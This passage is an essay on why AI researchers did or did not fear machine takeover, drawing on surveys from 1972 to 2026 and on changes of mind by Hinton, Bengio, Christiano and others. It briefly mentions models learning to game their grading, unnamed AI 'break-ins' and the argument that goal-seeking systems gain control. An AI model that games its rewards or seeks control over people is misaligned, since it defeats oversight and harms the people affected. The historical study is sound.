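METR has asked companies to log such incidents and allow independent investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions are which underlying "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. An equivalent investigation of MYCIN would have meant reading its rules.

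## What surveys and changes of mind show

If learning systems gave people a reason for fear that expert systems did not, few researchers should have worried before learning systems spread. Those who became worried later should mention how the systems behave more than how powerful they are or how soon they will arrive. The earliest known survey fits the main explanation poorly, because many of its respondents were already worried in 1972, before expert systems were well known.

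### A question about takeover

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. When asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who replied thought it negligible. Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Michie did not report exact counts or how many people skipped the question. If all 67 answered it, roughly 30 thought the risk at least substantial.

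In 1972 hardly any programs learned, so these people had become worried without seeing modern learning systems. But the question was about future machines, and Michie's article shows what kind he had in mind. He wrote that to count as artificial intelligence, a program should be able to do most of the following: represent its surroundings, make plans, recover when a plan fails, accept new goals and work out how to reach them, and revise itself based on past successes and failures. This list is close to the four features. Michie excluded the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, which he compared to the reflexes of an insect, because programmers had written routines for every probable situation. MYCIN would have failed his test for much the same reason.

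Someone could therefore fear a takeover by machines like those on Michie's list without fearing one by MYCIN. If the survey's respondents had such machines in mind, their answers would be consistent with the main explanation, but nobody knows whether they did.

The survey is harder to reconcile with the view that people stayed calm because human-level AI seemed distant. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, reports that about 27% of respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later still. Most of them thought such machines were decades away, yet about half of those who answered the takeover question saw a serious risk. Expecting a long wait evidently did not stop people from acknowledging a danger when asked, though it could still have stopped them from raising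 the subject themselves.

### The meeting at Lake Como

Michie had first used the questionnaire in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, where ten men from research, industry and banking met to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) describes the meeting from archives. The risks the men listed included losing control of systems too complex to understand, city-wide control networks that disregarded human values, and new tools for "political megalomaniacs". In the conclusion they then signed, they proposed no action and stated that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

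John McCarthy, who attended, thought programs could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, but that nobody knew how long it would take. He told the group it was "too early to speculate". He also expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies, so waiting had an advantage as well as a risk.

Michie also had reason to be cautious because James Lighthill was completing a report for the British government that criticised Michie's field and threatened his funding. In 1971 Michie had planned a meeting on the "social responsibility" of researchers, devoted entirely to threats. By the time it took place, the title referred to "social implications" and the agenda gave benefits about as much room as risks. Powell concludes that it was disingenuous to claim that 1972 was too early, and that threats to funding were part of the motive. The change of agenda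 is well documented, but the motive is partly inferred from the timing.

This is better evidence for the research-culture explanation than McCarthy's calm private letter to Minsky four years later. Researchers were willing to answer "substantial" on a questionnaire and list dangers at a villa, but they did not want to make the subject part of their work. Michie tried to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants.

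### What doctors asked for

Researchers knew how the programs worked, so their opinions are a poor guide to how expert systems seemed to other people. A survey of doctors is a better guide. In 1981 Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, who had written MYCIN, published the answers of 146 physicians, some of whom had signed up for a course on medical computing. Teach and Shortliffe asked them which uses of computers doctors would accept, what effects they expected, and what they would demand of a program that gave advice.

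The doctors generally welcomed programs that would help them manage patients and resisted those that seemed to intrude on that role. They most wanted a program to be able to explain its advice, and cared much less that it never make a mistake. They also gave a high rating to the ability to learn new information from medical experts, so they saw learning as a useful feature that programs lacked rather than as a threat.

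Most of the worries listed in the questionnaire were professional, such as legal trouble and damage to a doctor's standing. Teach and Shortliffe did not ask whether a program might pursue aims of its own, so the results don't show whether any doctor had thought of this. They do show that doctors could worry about a computer taking over part of their job while still thinking of it as a tool. Doctors who had chosen to attend a computing course may have been friendlier to computers than their colleagues.

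### Forecasts during the expert-systems boom

Muehlhauser reviewed histories of AI and traced many published predictions to their original sources. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how badly the early forecasts had turned out. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that would be commercially useful in narrow fields.

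This directly supports the distance explanation. A buyer in 1984 could believe that expert systems would transform business without believing that they were a step towards a machine with human abilities. Such a buyer had no need to ask what goals that machine might have. A collection of 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

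The collection is incomplete, though, because it omits Solomonoff's 1985 forecast. Muehlhauser calls his conclusions impressions and warns that the people who collected the forecasts might have found different forecasts if they had known different people.

Some of his evidence also supports the main explanation. In 1984 *Fortune* reported that expert systems had fewer of the traits associated with intelligence, "such as the ability to learn", than code-breaking programs from the Second World War. So at least one journalist had noticed the missing feature at the height of the boom. The article used it to argue that the programs were overrated and did not discuss their safety. At a panel the same year, Drew McDermott spoke of "deep unease" among experienced AI researchers, who feared that high expectations would end in disappointment and an "AI winter".

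Beliefs about how distant AI was also poorly explain when particular people spoke up. Minsky predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation, but he warned about goal-achieving programs in 1984, when the field had become more cautious. I. J. Good fits this explanation better. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, but he kept discussing its implications.

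Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts' timelines between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005, so nobody appears to have measured opinion while expert systems were most prominent. In 2006, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants estimated when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Human-level AI may therefore have seemed even further off after the boom than in 1972, although the two surveys asked different questions of different audiences.

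### Comparing the later surveys

Surveys became more common once researchers began to discuss existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, led surveys of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

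| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Unknown | "Takeover" by intelligent machines | About half "negligible", most others "substantial" |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming machines that can do most jobs | Mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 21% | "Extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction | Median 5% |
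| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 15% | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, in three versions | Median 5% or 10% |

The figures are not directly comparable. The 18% is a mean and the 5% is a median, so the drop between them does not show that researchers had become less worried. A few very high answers raise a mean a great deal but barely move a median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one version of the 2023 question, which 1,321 people answered. The figures also refer to different outcomes. Machines could take over human affairs without causing human extinction, and an "extremely bad" outcome could come from people misusing AI that had no goals.

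The choice of respondents matters at least as much. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence put the average probability of an extremely bad outcome at 24%. The figure was 18% for participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% for the most-cited AI authors and 6% for members of a Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the two more worried groups attended. Those groups also had much higher response rates, 65% and 49%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. The contrast might reflect a culture of calm among technical researchers, or simply who attends a conference about the future of AI.

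Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, a question that bears on the main explanation more directly than the risk figures do. About 40% of respondents chose neural networks and 21% chose logic-based systems, the tradition to which expert systems belonged. If people feared learning systems because of their design, those who expected neural networks to succeed should perhaps have been more worried. But Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and their later predictions. This is a weak test, because respondents could choose several approaches and the example in the survey report is about predicted dates rather than risk.

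The AI Impacts surveys are easier to compare because their questions stayed nearly the same. According to Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. If researchers had been calm mainly because they thought such machines were far off, their risk estimates should have risen when the forecasts shortened. However, people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while many individuals change their minds. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences and journals.

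Because the response rate was low, worried people may have been overrepresented. Grace replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who began answering reached the end. Stronger evidence against this bias is that people who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. By contrast, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of about 50% before the event began. Wording remains a problem, since in one study a different prompt produced extinction estimates nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that this result generalizes.

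There are few newer figures. In October 2025 Grace said the results of the 2024 survey were coming soon. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That is a strong sign of concern, but it cannot be added to the series of probability estimates because it is an opinion about policy. None of these surveys established whether researchers worried because AI learns, because it is powerful or because it is arriving soon.

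### Shorter forecasts and stronger systems

People who have publicly changed their minds give reasons. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both dismissed fears of uncontrollable AI in the mid-2010s. By 2025, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Hinton put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20% and Bengio at 20%. These figures are roughly comparable at best, because people define catastrophe differently.

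Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer thought so. Two months later, Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to a few years or decades. Both men were responding to systems such as ChatGPT, so their forecasts shortened as new capabilities appeared. The weakness and distance explanations predict that people would change their minds for these reasons.

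Speed was also the main concern of the 1,171 AI company employees who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support ways of pacing it. In their comments, one signatory expects AI to exceed the best people on almost every measure, and another has repeatedly been surprised by the rate of progress. The signatories hardly mention goals. But they are a self-selected group, and a statement written to attract over a thousand names probably leaves out the more disputed reasons.

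### Learning and the pursuit of goals

Learning plays a large part in Hinton's account, but not quite the same part as in the main explanation. In interviews in 2023, he pointed out that language models had far fewer connections than the human brain but knew much more than any one person, and he suggested that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's. Many copies of a model can also share what each one learns, which people cannot do. These are reasons to think that learning makes machines powerful, but they do not explain why a machine would seem to want something.

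Hinton argued that a system that can set its own intermediate goals may discover that gaining more control helps with almost anything else it is trying to do. Omohundro had made much the same argument in 2008, using the example of a chess robot. Hinton appears to have taken the idea seriously only when he had begun to believe that machines might soon be capable enough for it to matter.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, comes closest to the main explanation. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him in September as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, Forbes Australia reported, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reason was that training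 rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

That warning combines learning, goals and speed. Christiano already took the danger seriously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his earlier estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 46%, so the striking change by 2026 was in how soon he thought it might happen. The fear of badly chosen rewards predates the behaviour of recent models, including that summer's break-ins, which made it more urgent.

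### Reasons not to listen

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who was already worried about extinction when he began his doctorate, has described how colleagues reacted to his concerns in the 2010s. Some were openly hostile, while others listened politely, said it sounded interesting and went back to their own subjects, even when he had just told them that AI might kill everyone. He recalls that many researchers thought the relevant kind of AI was too far off to worry about, which is the distance explanation.

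He also recalls that colleagues dismissed Stuart Russell, who began warning about uncontrolled AI in 2013, as a researcher from the old symbolic tradition. Deep learning had long been the underdog and was finally succeeding, so its supporters did not much want to hear that success might be dangerous. Specialists in learning systems thus discounted a warning partly because they associated Russell with AI that did not learn, which the main explanation would not lead anyone to expect.

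Bengio has said something similar about himself. Researchers want to feel good about their work, he says, and this made it easier for him to look away from the risks. Krueger thinks the subject had gained some legitimacy by 2016, helped by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first workshop on AI safety at a major machine-learning conference, yet most researchers remained uninterested. In his view, it took the arrival of large language models to show the whole field that the problems were real. If he is right, the worry came from changes in the technology, and the subject's legitimacy only made it easier to express.

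All these accounts are recollections, and people do not always know what changed their minds. A scientist may remember a striking demonstration more readily than a gradual change in what colleagues found acceptable. Krueger, who had argued for years that the danger was real, has an obvious reason to remember the critics as complacent. The sample is also skewed towards people whose change of mind was newsworthy, since a researcher who considered the same evidence and stayed calm would be much less likely to give an interview about it.

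### Researchers who remain unconvinced

LeCun is the most useful exception, because he knows neural networks as well as Hinton and Bengio do. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, animals evolved a survival instinct, but a machine need not have one unless somebody builds it in. LeCun has also argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence would require.

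The first argument is against the idea that learning systems will come to have dangerous aims, and the second is a version of the claim that current systems are too weak. Omohundro's chess robot is a possible reply to the first, since his argument does not depend on evolution. Three people who spent decades developing the same learning methods, and shared a prize for them, reached very different conclusions about the danger, so familiarity with learning systems is not enough to make someone afraid of them.
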